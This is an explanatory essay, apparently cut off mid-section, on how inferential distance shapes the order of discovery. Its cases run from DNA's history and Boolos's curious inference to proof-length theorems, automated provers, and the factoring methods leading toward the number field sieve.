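# How inferential distance affects which insights researchers reach, with cases from mathematics and AI safety

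## What does it mean for an idea to be near or far?

Inferential distance is the number and difficulty of the reasoning steps needed to get from the facts, concepts and methods a person or field already has to a new idea. An inferential step is a move from accepted ideas to a new one that a competent person can follow without further explanation. An idea is near if it is one or two easy steps away, and far if the chain of steps is long or hard.

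Some ideas that look like a single step from common knowledge went undiscovered for decades, while small groups of specialists finished constructions that took many steps, most of them hard. This is surprising if one expects researchers to find near ideas first. How much distance affects the order of discovery is an open question. The question is easy to muddle because the best-known essay on inferential distance is about explaining an idea to someone else.

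### Distance between a speaker and an audience

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, argued in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (October 2007) that people underestimate how many steps separate their listeners from their conclusions. LessWrong, the online forum that grew up around his essays, defines the inferential distance between two people, for a given item of knowledge, as the steps or concepts they need to share before one can explain it to the other.

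His example is a biologist who defends evolution by calling it the simplest explanation. This is a strong argument to a physicist, because physicists learn a history, from Newton to Einstein, in which simple theories repeatedly beat complicated ones, so they trust simplicity as a guide to truth. A listener without that training hears a mildly interesting remark that has no obvious use for understanding office politics or fixing a car. The listener concludes that the biologist is arrogant, and the biologist, to whom the argument seems decisive, concludes that the listener is a fool. The same theory is near for the physicist and far for the other listener, who would first need to hear what counts as evidence and why simplicity matters.

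Yudkowsky offers an evolutionary explanation for why speakers so regularly misjudge inferential distance. Humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, where everyone shared nearly all background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but never had to explain what an oasis is or why people drink water. Almost everything one person knew was within one step of what everyone else knew, and a person who made a claim with no visible support was probably lying or confused. On this account, people today bring the same expectations to conversations about theories that rest on a hundred steps.

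This is a conjecture. The essay gives no data for it, only the author's impression that when explanations fail, the explainer has usually gone back one step when two or more were needed. But the example of the biologist and the physicist doesn't depend on it, because their listeners are at different distances from evolution regardless of why speakers overlook this.

### Explaining and discovering

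The biologist in the example already knows the theory. Other people have followed the steps that lead to it, so the biologist only has to decide how far back to begin. A researcher looking for something new has to choose among many possible next steps without knowing which ones lead to a new idea. For discovery, the relevant distance is between what researchers in a field already know and an idea nobody has had yet.

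The two distances can differ greatly for the same idea, as they do for the structure of DNA. Gunther Stent, a molecular geneticist who knew many of the people in the race to find it, summed up the essence of James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 discovery in six words, "DNA is a double-strand, self-complementary helix." In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), Stent guessed how others would have made the discovery without them. One researcher might have seen that the molecule is a double helix, and another might later have recognised the hydrogen bonds that hold the strands together. A third might have worked out that each of the larger chemical units, or bases, pairs with a smaller one, a fourth might have identified the exact pairs, and a fifth might have seen how the arrangement allows the molecule to copy itself. He expected this to take many months or years, during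 which other researchers would publish wrong structures.

That is an informed guess about what would have happened, but Linus Pauling, one of the most eminent chemists of his century, did propose a wrong structure for DNA, with three strands. Hook (2021), in *Scientific Dissent*, says the proposal contained an elementary chemistry mistake. A student today can get past Pauling's error by reading one sentence.

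Part of the reason is that the student starts with more background knowledge. Schools now teach what a base is and what it means for two strands to be complementary, largely because of the discovery. That an idea is easy to explain today is therefore poor evidence that it was once easy to find. Conversely, a specialist may reach a result in one short step from what she already knows, then need a semester to explain it to anyone outside her field.

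### Discoveries with no path back to accepted knowledge

Stent asked whether calling a discovery "ahead of its time" means anything more than that it made no impact. He proposed that a discovery is premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to canonical knowledge, meaning knowledge that a field generally accepts.

His main example is Oswald Avery's identification of DNA as the genetic material in 1944. Avery and his colleagues worked with two strains of a bacterium that causes pneumonia. One strain grows a protective capsule and is virulent; the other has lost the ability to make the capsule and is comparatively harmless. When they added an extract of the virulent strain to the harmless one, some of the harmless bacteria regained the capsule. They purified the active substance and showed that it was DNA.

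Geneticists had good reason to find this baffling. Until well into the 1930s, most scientists thought DNA was a small molecule containing one each of four units. Even after they learned that it was far larger, they widely assumed that the same four units repeated along it in a fixed order, making it as monotonous as starch or cellulose. A molecule that is always the same cannot carry hereditary information. Proteins vary greatly, so geneticists thought they carried it instead. Avery saw the difficulty and wrote in his paper that if his results held up, DNA must have a biological specificity whose chemical basis nobody yet knew.

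Stent supports his claim that Avery's result was premature with the proceedings of a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics. Only one of the 20 essayists who surveyed the field made more than a passing reference to the result, and he doubted that the active substance was pure DNA.

By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that DNA's four units do not occur in equal amounts and that their proportions vary with the organism, so DNA might not be monotonous after all. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80 percent of its DNA enters the cell and at least 80 percent of its protein stays outside. Geneticists could now connect DNA to heredity, and within months they were speculating about a genetic code. Avery's finding was the same as it had been eight years earlier, but it had become near because accepted knowledge had moved towards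 it.

Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who began his career in those years, disputed this example. Some months before Stent's paper appeared, he had rejected the idea that his colleagues neglected Avery. In *Reply to H. V. Wyatt* (1972), he recalled that when he and Edward Tatum announced in 1946 that bacteria can recombine their genes, the audience pressed them incessantly on whether they were merely seeing Avery's effect again. His first laboratory project had been an attempt to repeat that effect in a mould. He later wrote a direct rebuttal, *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery*, and submitted it to Scientific American, which did not publish it.

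This evidence counts more against Stent's history than against his definition. Stent claimed that geneticists could do little with Avery's result, not that they were ignorant of it, and Lederberg's experiment with the mould did fail. Lederberg also accepted that the biological meaning of Avery's work was in doubt until other researchers extended it. But he thought the work was worth building on, which suggests that the idea was nearer to him than to the essayists of 1950.

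Hook explains this difference by adding the words "in a field" to the end of the definition. Microbiologists quickly repeated Avery's work in other bacteria. Protein chemists objected that a trace of protein in the extract might be responsible for the result. Most geneticists studied higher organisms, lacked the biochemistry to judge that objection, and ignored the finding. So "accepted knowledge" is too coarse a starting point when several fields have a stake in the same result, because each field has its own accepted knowledge.

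Stent's criterion also doesn't depend on whether an idea is true. He applied it to a claim from his own time, that an animal can acquire a memory by eating or being injected with tissue extract from a trained animal. Neurophysiologists had scarcely bothered to check the experiments. Stent thought the results might well be false, but he called the theory premature either way, because no chain of reasonable inferences linked it to what anyone knew about the brain. He concluded that one can recognise prematurity without hindsight, which seems too confident. Scientists at the time can observe only that nobody has found a chain, and it may take just one clever person to find it.

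### Steps, difficulty and people

Inferential distance consists of both the number of steps to an idea and the difficulty of each step. Stent's phrase "a series of simple logical steps" combines the two, but they should be considered separately. Twenty routine deductions may be less of an obstacle than a single step that requires someone to give up a belief everyone shares.

How many people could take a step is a separate question from how hard the step is. Only people with a particular training could take a specialist step, but it may be easy for them. For example, Pauling later said there was "no reason why" he could not have discovered the alpha helix, a coiled shape common in proteins, eleven years earlier "after a few hours of work". The distance was short for him, although very few other people could have covered it that quickly.

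How soon someone takes a step depends on how many people are trying, as well as on how hard the step is. Suppose, for illustration, that a qualified person who thinks about a problem for a year has a one in a hundred chance of taking the step. If a thousand qualified people work on the problem, one of them should succeed in about five weeks on average. If only five do, the average wait for the same step is twenty years. This calculation assumes that everyone who could take the step is trying to.

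Pauling's remark comes from *Postmature scientific discovery* (1986), in which the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman and the same Joshua Lederberg set out a counterpart to Stent's idea. They call a discovery postmature if scientists are surprised, looking back, that nobody made it sooner. It must have been technically achievable earlier with the methods of the time, and scientists working then must have been able to understand it and appreciate its implications. Their main example is genetic recombination in bacteria, which Lederberg himself discovered with Tatum in 1946. Zuckerman and Lederberg judge that the discovery was feasible in principle by 1908.

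A postmature discovery is, roughly, a near idea that arrived late. Zuckerman and Lederberg caution that historians can observe that scientists neglected a published result, but can only conjecture that they could have reached an unpublished one sooner. The people making that conjecture already know the answer. Pauling, for example, already had the finished helix when he estimated his few hours of work.

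### The puzzle

A clear recent statement of the problem comes from AI safety, the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or goals that conflict with what people want. Many of its researchers worry most about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

In November 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, published *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a short strategic argument about which problems the field should work on. Dai (2025) argued that work on problems that company leaders and policymakers already understand may have little value, or even do harm. In the discussion that followed, he called it "crazy" that he could still find something "this simple and obvious (in retrospect)" to write about. People had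 been seriously discussing existential risk from AI for two to three decades. The argument was a short inferential distance from concepts they already used, and no reader had yet pointed him to an earlier explicit statement of it.

Dai compared this with the general number field sieve, a method for factoring large whole numbers into primes. *The number field sieve* (Stevenhagen, 2008) describes the basic technique as exploiting factorisations in a well-chosen algebraic number field, an enlarged number system that most people never encounter. Dai's impression was that the sieve required many more steps, and longer ones, and that only a few number theorists could have taken each step, provided they were available and thinking about factoring at the time. Mathematicians still built the sieve. By contrast, the step in Dai's own post was one that "seemingly anyone could have made".

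The comparison rests partly on how Dai judged his own argument in hindsight. Some readers replied that other people in the field had reasoned this way before, and Dai allowed that some may have grasped the point intuitively without writing it down, so the length of the delay is open to dispute. But if his description is even roughly right, the argument needed fewer and easier steps than the sieve, and far more people could have taken them. Dai could not explain the delay and asked his readers whether they could.

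## How long is a chain of reasoning, and what shortens it?

Wei Dai judged by impression that the number field sieve was many steps away and his own argument only a few. Logicians can count steps exactly in a formal proof, which is a list of lines where each line is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The length of a proof is the number of lines or symbols in it, and the distance from a set of premises to a conclusion is the length of the shortest proof. That distance depends heavily on which concepts the rules let people use.

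### Boolos's curious inference

The philosopher George Boolos gave a vivid example in *A Curious Inference* (1987). His argument has five premises:

1. f(n, 1) = s1, for every n
2. f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x), for every x
3. f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)), for every n and x
4. D(1)
5. If D(x), then D(sx), for every x

The conclusion is D(f(ssss1, ssss1)).

The argument is easiest to follow if 1 is the number one and s means "the next number after", so that ssss1 is 5. Premises 1 to 3 define f, a function that takes two numbers and returns a number. D is some property of numbers. Premise 4 is that 1 has the property, and premise 5 is that whenever a number has it, the next number does too. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property.

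Most people who have seen proof by induction will accept this immediately. The property passes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on through the whole numbers, and f(5, 5) is a whole number.

The trouble is that f(5, 5) is so large. Premises 1 and 2 make f(1, x) equal to 2x. By premise 3, f(2, x) is then repeated doubling, or 2 to the power x, and f(3, x) is repeated exponentiation, a tower of x twos. So f(3, 3) is 2 to the power 4, or 16, and f(3, 4) is 2 to the power 16, or 65,536. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and a tower of only five twos is a number with 19,729 digits. f(5, 5) is much larger than f(4, 4).

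First-order logic is a formal language in which "all" and "some" range only over individual objects, such as numbers. It cannot express the argument that D holds for f(5, 5) by induction because f(5, 5) is a whole number. The obvious first-order proof starts from D(1) and applies premise 5 repeatedly until it reaches D(f(5, 5)). Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, report that a first-order proof without lemmas needs a number of steps comparable to f(5, 5).

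Boolos also proved that any derivation of the conclusion in an ordinary textbook system, the one in Benson Mates's *Elementary Logic*, has at least f(4, 4) symbols (Ketland 2025, *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*). A first-order proof exists, but the universe doesn't contain enough atoms to write it down.

### The same conclusion in about a page

Second-order logic also lets "all" and "some" range over properties of objects, or equivalently over sets of them. It includes a principle called comprehension, by which every condition that can be stated in the language defines the set of things that meet it. Boolos used this principle to prove the conclusion in about a page.

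The proof begins with two definitions. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and if, whenever it contains a number, it also contains the next one. N is the set of things that belong to every inductive set. Informally, N is just the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, but its definition is second-order because it refers to every inductive set. In Ketland's version the argument then runs like this:

1. N is itself inductive. The number 1 belongs to every inductive set, and if x belongs to every inductive set then so does sx. Hence 5 is in N.
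2. By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive set. Members of N belong to every inductive set, so they all have D.
3. If y is in N, then so is f(1, y). By premise 1, f(1, 1) is 2, which is in N. If f(1, y) is in N, then f(1, sy) is two places further along, by premise 2, and is in N as well. So the values of y for which f(1, y) is in N form an inductive set, and this set includes all of N.
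4. Suppose that, for some x, f(x, y) is in N whenever y is. Then the same is true of sx. By premise 1, f(sx, 1) is 2. If f(sx, y) is in N, then by premise 3 f(sx, sy) is f applied to x and a member of N, which is in N by the supposition.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together show that f(x, y) is in N whenever x and y are. So f(5, 5) is in N, and by step 2 it has D.

Nobody has to work out f(5, 5) at any point. The same page, with trivial changes, would prove that f(100, 100) has the property.

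Boolos concluded that first-order logic cannot be a good model of how readers see that the argument is valid, because they see it so quickly. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, pointed out that the short proof assumes that there are sets, so philosophers who deny that sets and numbers exist cannot accept it as their reason for believing the conclusion. Both proofs use the same five premises, but the short one also uses the comprehension principle, so it starts from a larger stock of knowledge.

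### Stronger systems shorten proofs without limit

In 1936, Kurt Gödel claimed that moving from one order of arithmetic to the next drastically shortens the proofs of infinitely many theorems that the lower system could already prove. First-order arithmetic is about numbers, second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. It was already clear that each move up also makes some new theorems provable.

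Buss (2021) gives the exact statement in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. Suppose a theorem can be proved in arithmetic of some order, and its proof in arithmetic of the next order takes n steps. No computable function of n gives an upper limit, for all such theorems, on the length of the shortest proof in the lower-order system. Boolos's f grows fast, but not fast enough to be such a limit.

In a still stronger version, there is a fixed number k and an infinite list of theorems such that the higher system proves each theorem in at most k steps, but no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them in the lower system.

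Gödel's claim measured length in steps, and he published no proof of it. Other logicians later proved it for length in symbols, which is a different measure because one step can contain an arbitrarily long formula. For length in steps, there were only partial results for restricted languages until 1994. That year, 58 years after Gödel announced the claim, Buss published what he called the first publicly known proof in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*.

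These theorems guarantee that some proofs become enormously shorter in a stronger system, but they don't establish how much shorter the proof of a typical theorem becomes. Buss proved them using artificial statements, each of which is roughly the claim that it has no short proof itself. Boolos's example is valuable partly because it isn't about proofs.

### What a lemma saves

People can also shorten a proof by proving lemmas, without moving to a stronger system. The following example uses only first-order logic and simplifies a construction in Buss's *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (2012).

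Suppose that 0 has some property, and that whenever a number has it, so does the next. Proving that 1,024 has the property by going up one number at a time takes 1,024 steps. For a shorter proof, call x safe if adding 2ˣ to any number with the property gives another number with the property. Then 0 is safe, because 2⁰ is 1. And if x is safe, so is x + 1, because adding 2ˣ twice is the same as adding 2ˣ⁺¹. Applying this lemma ten times shows that 10 is safe, so adding 2¹⁰ to 0 shows that 1,024 has the property.

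The same trick works on safe jumps. Zero is a safe jump, and whenever a number is a safe jump, so is the next number, which means one can define jumps among the safe jumps. Ten steps at this new level show that 1,024 is a safe jump, and therefore that 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits, has the original property. Each further level lets the proof reach numbers one exponential higher.

Logicians call the use of a lemma in a proof a cut. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that one can remove every cut from a first-order proof and still prove the same conclusion. In the late 1970s, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed how much longer the proof can become.

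Orevkov (1979), in *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, constructed a series of formulas, one for each whole number k, whose proofs grow only in proportion to k if lemmas are allowed. Without lemmas, proof length eventually exceeds every elementary function of k, which roughly means that it grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. For k = 6, the shortest proof with lemmas has at most 253 lines, but a proof by resolution, a lemma-free method on which many automated provers rely, needs at least 10¹⁹²⁰⁰ clauses.

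Buss's 2012 paper gives close upper and lower bounds on the size of a proof after its lemmas are removed. Let T(k, n) be a tower of k twos with n on top, so that T(0, n) = n and T(k + 1, n) is 2 to the power T(k, n). For a given proof, let d be the greatest nesting depth of logical symbols in any of its lemmas, and let h be the number of inferences on its longest branch, not counting bookkeeping steps. Then there is a lemma-free proof of the same result with size at most T(d + 1, h). There are also proofs with arbitrarily large d whose lemma-free versions all have size at least T(d − c, 0), where c is a small constant. Earlier lower bounds had towers only about a quarter or half as high as d.

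The upper limit also shows that first-order lemmas cannot make Boolos's first-order proof short enough to write down. If a first-order proof is that short, the number of its inferences and the depth of its lemmas are of ordinary physical size, so removing the lemmas gives a proof no longer than a tower of roughly that height. But f(5, 5) is far larger than any such tower. The proof instead needs a lemma about every inductive set, which first-order logic cannot express, as Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) explain in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*.

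### The definitions that provers had to be given

Once someone has defined N, the rest of Boolos's proof is fairly routine, which suggests that most of the difficulty is in the definition. Researchers can check this with automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs without human guidance. As early as 2001, Benzmüller and Kerber used Boolos's example in *A Lost Proof* to argue that first-order search may be the wrong approach even to first-order problems.

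In the 2022 experiments, Benzmüller and colleagues gave the problem to five provers that can handle higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic, with 300 seconds of computing time per attempt. Current provers of this kind could not solve it without help. The researchers then supplied two definitions, called "ind" and "p". The first defines an inductive set. The second is true of x and y if f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set, and so to N. They also tried merging the two into one definition, and they gave each version either as an equation or as a statement that such a property exists.

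| Help supplied | Provers that succeeded, with computing time |
|---|---|
| Two definitions, as equations | E (13.8 s), Zipperposition (85.7 s), Leo-III (231.0 s) |
| Two definitions, as existence statements | Leo-III (215.8 s) |
| One merged definition, as an equation | E (0.3 s) |
| One merged definition, as an existence statement | E (0.2 s) |

Neither of the other two provers, cvc5 and Vampire, appears among the successes in these runs, although a reviewer got a proof from an earlier version of Vampire with special settings. E's proof from the two definitions has 45 inferences. E also found the lemmas by itself, including the main one, which corresponds to step 4 above. This surprised the researchers because Boolos had supplied the lemmas by hand.

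The provers could take dozens of correct steps in seconds, but they could not introduce the lemma that made a short proof possible. Their builders mostly adopted search methods that avoid this kind of step, called a cut, because a program that may introduce any lemma has endlessly many to choose from. Avoiding cuts makes the search more reliable but excludes some short proofs.

In 2022 the researchers thought full automation was within reach, since a program could routinely try a definition like "ind" whenever a problem contains a function of this type. Four years later, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto still describe such provers as generally unable to introduce the definitions they need, and a person still supplies the notion of an inductive set. This finding concerns programs built to avoid cuts, and other kinds of program may do better. It also doesn't show that definitions are always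 the hard part, because Boolos chose his example to make one definition matter as much as possible.

### Shorter chains in practice

Ordinary arguments depend on concepts in the same way. In an example from Ketland's 2005 paper, 100 people in a room each live in one of the 99 houses on a street, so at least two of them share a house. Anyone who can count sees this immediately, and a proof that uses numbers and functions takes a few lines.

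Without numbers, the statement that there are 100 people becomes a long formula with a separate variable for each person and clauses to ensure that they are all different. Ketland's informed guess was that the shortest first-order derivation from such formulas would probably have more than 100 million symbols, though logicians have found cleverer proofs of related formulas than one might expect. Yet when he told non-mathematicians that a few people would have to share because there were 20 people and only 15 handouts, they called it obvious. The concept of number is so familiar that people don't notice how many steps it saves them.

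A good explanation can reduce inferential distance even when it makes the text longer, because the distance depends on the difficulty of the steps as well as their number. Boolos's sketch of the second-order proof takes up less than a page, and Ketland calls it highly condensed. Ketland rewrote it as fourteen lemmas over several pages, then verified each one with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs. His version is longer than the sketch, but each step is easier to follow.

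Chris Olah and Shan Carter, editors of the machine learning journal *Distill*, called this kind of work distillation in their essay *Research Debt* (2017). Researchers often publish ideas with awkward notation and poor explanations and then move on to the next result, leaving readers to work out what a better explanation would have told them. Olah and Carter argued that this is bad for a field, because an author has to explain an idea well only once, while a bad explanation makes extra work for every reader. They compared the accumulated work to debt. The essay doesn't measure how much time distillation saves, but its reasoning is sound for any idea with many readers, though weaker for a result that only a few specialists will ever need.

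Formal libraries are collections of definitions and theorems that a computer has checked. They shorten a chain of reasoning because people writing a new proof can cite any of these theorems as a single step instead of proving it again. One of the most extensive is mathlib, which volunteers write in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. According to the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*, it has more than 107,000 definitions and 220,000 theorems from 588 contributors. Lean's website puts it at nearly two million lines and describes building formal proofs from scratch as impractical.

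Those lines are abbreviations. Contributors write short commands, and Lean generates the detailed proofs from them. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, part of a site that compares programs for checking Lean proofs, gives the size of the whole library in full detail as 112.1 million lines, or 5.9 gigabytes. That is more than fifty times as many lines, although the two counts use different kinds of line and may come from different dates. Lemmas still shorten the detailed version, because it refers to earlier theorems by name instead of repeating their proofs.

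A library only helps people who know what is in it. Someone who needs a theorem and doesn't know that mathlib has it may prove it again from the beginning, taking many steps when they could have cited it in one.

### What proof length leaves out

Proof length measures how much work it takes to check a proof. One program in the Lean Kernel Arena checks all of mathlib in 63 seconds, but that doesn't indicate how long 588 people took to write the library. A one-page proof may take an afternoon or decades to find, because whoever looks for it also has to try steps that lead nowhere.

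In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a given formula has a proof of at most n symbols. He wrote that if the time grew only in proportion to n, or to n squared, a machine could completely replace the mental work of mathematicians on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. He thought such slow growth was entirely possible. As Buss explains in his 2021 talk, it would imply that P equals NP, or roughly that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists now doubt that P equals NP, but nobody has settled the question.

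Informal arguments have no comparable measure, even of the work of checking them. People would have to agree on the premises and on what counts as one step before they could count the steps in the case for evolution, or in Dai's argument about AI safety. Writers also leave steps out. The logician Gottlob Frege warned in 1893 that "the length of a proof ought not to be measured by the yard", because a writer can easily make a proof look short by skipping links. The count also depends on who is listening, as it did for the biologist's audience, so when Dai describes his argument as a single step, he is partly making a claim about which concepts almost everyone in the field already had.

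## How did mathematicians reach the general number field sieve?

Factoring a whole number means finding the primes that multiply to make it, as 3 and 5 make 15. The general number field sieve, Wei Dai's example of a distant idea, is the fastest practical method known for factoring a large number with no small factors and no special form. Mathematicians reached it in about ten steps over nearly 350 years, starting with a letter Pierre de Fermat wrote in about 1643 and ending with a design a small group finished by 1990. Some steps took decades even though they needed only school algebra, and the hardest steps came last, in quick succession.

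The obvious way to factor a number is trial division, dividing it by the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until one divides it exactly. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the search can stop there. For a 20-digit number, this can still take about 450 million divisions.

### Fermat, Legendre and Gauss

Fermat's method factors a number by writing it as a difference of two squares, because x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y). Every odd composite number can be factored this way. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, describes missing this step at a school mathematics contest in about 1960, when he had five minutes to factor 8051. He spent a couple of minutes looking for a clever method, then started trial division too late to finish. He could have written 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which is 83 × 97.

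To factor n with this method, one takes each square above n in turn, subtracts n and checks whether the result is a square. This is quick when the two factors are close together, as in Fermat's example, 2,027,651,281 = 44,021 × 46,061. Otherwise it can be slower than trial division. For 2041 = 13 × 157, it succeeds only on the fortieth try, when 85² − 2041 = 72².

For more than two centuries, mathematicians put most of their effort elsewhere, according to Elkenbracht-Huizing's *Historical Background of the Number Field Sieve Factoring Method*. In 1798 Adrien-Marie Legendre published a way to shorten trial division with quadratic residues. A quadratic residue of n is a number that differs from some square by a multiple of n. For example, 75 is a quadratic residue of 2041 because 46² is 2041 + 75. A quadratic residue of n is also a quadratic residue of every prime factor of n. But a number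 that isn't a square is a residue of only about half of all primes, so each new residue rules out about half the remaining candidate primes. Legendre tested 333,667, which has 106 primes below its square root. His residues ruled out all but seven, and none of the seven divided it, so he knew it was prime.

Carl Friedrich Gauss improved on this in 1801. The product of two quadratic residues is also a quadratic residue, and so is what remains after dividing out any square factor. Gauss looked for residues with only small prime factors and multiplied them so that most of the factors paired off into squares. For example, he multiplied −2 × 3 × 17 by 3 × 7 × 17 and dropped 3² and 17² to get −14. He could then look up the resulting small residues in a table he had prepared. Six of them ruled out every prime below the square root of 997,331 except 127, and 997,331 = 127 × 7853.

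### Seelhoff, Kraitchik and the factors of 2041

Gauss had paired off small primes to make squares, and Fermat had shown how to factor a number by writing it as a difference of two squares. In 1886 Paul Seelhoff combined the two ideas. He saw that n, the number to be factored, only has to divide the difference of the squares, not equal it. He used only what Gauss had known 85 years earlier. His example was the 12-digit number 7 × 2³⁴ + 1, from which he extracted the factor 317,306,291. The other factor is only 379, which trial division would have found quickly, so the example gave readers little reason to change methods.

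Historians differ over who deserves the credit. Maurice Kraitchik used the same idea in the 1920s, and Wagstaff, in *Integer factorization*, traces it back "at least" to him and to two Americans who wrote in 1931. Elkenbracht-Huizing insists that Seelhoff was first. Pomerance finds roots in both Gauss and Seelhoff but says Kraitchik brought the idea out of obscurity. Seelhoff's priority is compatible with Kraitchik's influence, and together they suggest that publishing the idea once was not enough to make it common knowledge in the field.

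Pomerance illustrates Kraitchik's version with the number 2041. The first square above it is 46². Subtracting 2041 from the squares of 46, 47, 48, 49, 50 and 51 gives 75, 168, 263, 360, 459 and 560. None of these is a square, so Fermat would have continued. Kraitchik could stop here because four of them have no prime factor above 7:

| x | x² − 2041 | Factorisation | Exponents of 2, 3, 5, 7 | The same, modulo 2 |
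|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 75 | 3 × 5² | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 47 | 168 | 2³ × 3 × 7 | 3, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| 49 | 360 | 2³ × 3² × 5 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 51 | 560 | 2⁴ × 5 × 7 | 4, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The fourth column lists how many times each prime appears, which mathematicians call the exponent vector. A number is a square exactly when all its exponents are even, so the last column gives only their remainders on division by 2. Multiplying numbers adds their exponents, and each position in the last column adds up to 2, so the product of all four values is a square. It is 2¹⁰ × 3⁴ × 5⁴ × 7², the square of 50,400.

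Each x² leaves the same remainder as x² − 2041 when divided by 2041, so (46 × 47 × 49 × 51)² leaves the same remainder as 50,400². When divided by 2041, 46 × 47 × 49 × 51 leaves 311 and 50,400 leaves 1416. Therefore 2041 divides 1416² − 311² = (1416 − 311) × (1416 + 311) = 1105 × 1727. It divides neither 1105 nor 1727, so it must share a factor with each. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, which is over two thousand years old and very fast, gives 13 for 1105 and 2041. Hence 2041 = 13 × 157.

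The last step sometimes fails. Using 41, 45 and 49 instead also produces two squares with the same remainder, but the greatest common divisor is 1, which is not a useful factor. At least half of such pairs succeed if n is odd and has two or more different prime factors, so anyone who fails can try another combination.

### Smaller numbers and a systematic way to combine them

The example depends on finding numbers with only small prime factors. A number is Y-smooth if none of its prime factors is larger than Y, so 75, 168, 360 and 560 are 7-smooth. Smooth numbers get rarer as numbers get larger: 46 percent of the whole numbers up to 100 are 7-smooth, compared with 14 percent up to 1,000 and about 0.13 percent up to a million. A method will therefore find smooth numbers more often if it produces smaller auxiliary numbers, which are the numbers it tries to combine into a square.

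D. H. Lehmer and R. E. Powers proposed such a method in 1931. It uses the continued fraction of √n, a standard procedure that yields a series of fractions a/b that get closer to √n. For each fraction, a² and a² − nb² leave the same remainder on division by n, and a² − nb² is always smaller than 2√n in absolute value. For 2041, the procedure begins with −16, 51, −35 and 48, and no later value exceeds 90. Kraitchik's sixth value was already 560.

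Legendre had used continued fractions to factor numbers in 1798, so this too was a short step for anyone who knew his work. But Lehmer and Powers didn't think their method was practical. Finding a suitable combination by hand was tedious, and it often produced only a useless divisor. Until 1970, the fastest factoring methods used special machines. F. W. Lawrence had suggested in 1896 that gears with different numbers of teeth could test many remainders at once, and Lehmer was the most prominent builder of such machines.

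Michael Morrison and John Brillhart made the 1931 idea practical in 1970. They chose a fixed list of small primes, called the factor base, and kept only the auxiliary numbers that were smooth, meaning that they factor completely over this list. They wrote the exponents modulo 2 as vectors, as in the table above, and used linear algebra to find a set of vectors that adds up to zero modulo 2. If the list contains B primes, B + 1 smooth numbers guarantee such a set. If negative numbers are allowed, the vectors need an extra position for the sign, and the guarantee takes B + 2. Their method factored the seventh Fermat number, 2¹²⁸ + 1, which has 39 digits.

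Pomerance finds it surprising that this strategy is essentially just linear algebra. Mathematicians had known how to solve systems of linear equations long before 1931, so the missing step was short. But they may not have overlooked anything useful for 39 years, because the procedure is valuable when a computer can repeat it on large collections of numbers, and Lehmer and Powers had no computer.

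### Why people started to care about factoring

For much of the twentieth century, only a few mathematicians tried to improve factoring methods. Pomerance recalls that most books largely ignored the problem, which was considered trivial because any number could be factored in principle.

Then in 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced the RSA encryption system. A user picks two large primes, keeps them secret, and publishes their product and a second number. Anyone can use the published numbers to encrypt a message to that user, but the known way to find the secret decryption key is to factor the product. RSA gave factoring a practical use and a clear measure of success. Elkenbracht-Huizing calls RSA and growing computing power an "enormous stimulus" to work on factoring methods. Wagstaff titles his account of the earlier period "The Dark Ages".

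Progress was fast after that. In 1970 mathematicians could barely factor a hard 20-digit number. By 1980 they commonly factored 50-digit numbers, and in 1990 the record was 116 digits. A Scientific American column had estimated that a 129-digit challenge number published by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman would be safe for 40 quadrillion years, but researchers factored it in 1994.

RSA explains only part of the progress in factoring. Morrison and Brillhart's method came seven years before it, and in the 1970s John Pollard also invented two methods for finding smaller factors. Better computers would have raised the records even without RSA. In October 1988 the factoring of a hard 100-digit number made the front page of the New York Times. Paderborn University's program *cuda-mpqs* now runs a version of the same algorithm on a single graphics processor and factors a 100-digit RSA challenge number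 in under a minute.

But faster computers alone cannot explain new algorithms. Morrison and Brillhart's method came eighty-four years after Seelhoff's paper, although the steps between them were fairly elementary. The steps that needed the most specialised training came within the thirteen years between RSA and the general number field sieve. If inferential distance alone determined how long each step took, these later steps should have taken longer than the earlier ones.

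### Sieving for smooth numbers

In the late 1970s Richard Schroeppel worked out how long these methods should take. He treated the auxiliary numbers as if they were random and asked how many one must examine before some of them multiply to a square. The answer depends on the limit Y for smoothness. Raising Y makes more numbers smooth, but it also lengthens the factor base, so one must collect more of them. Schroeppel found the best Y by assuming a result about how common smooth numbers are, which mathematicians proved only later. He never published the analysis, but it led him to a new method, the linear sieve.

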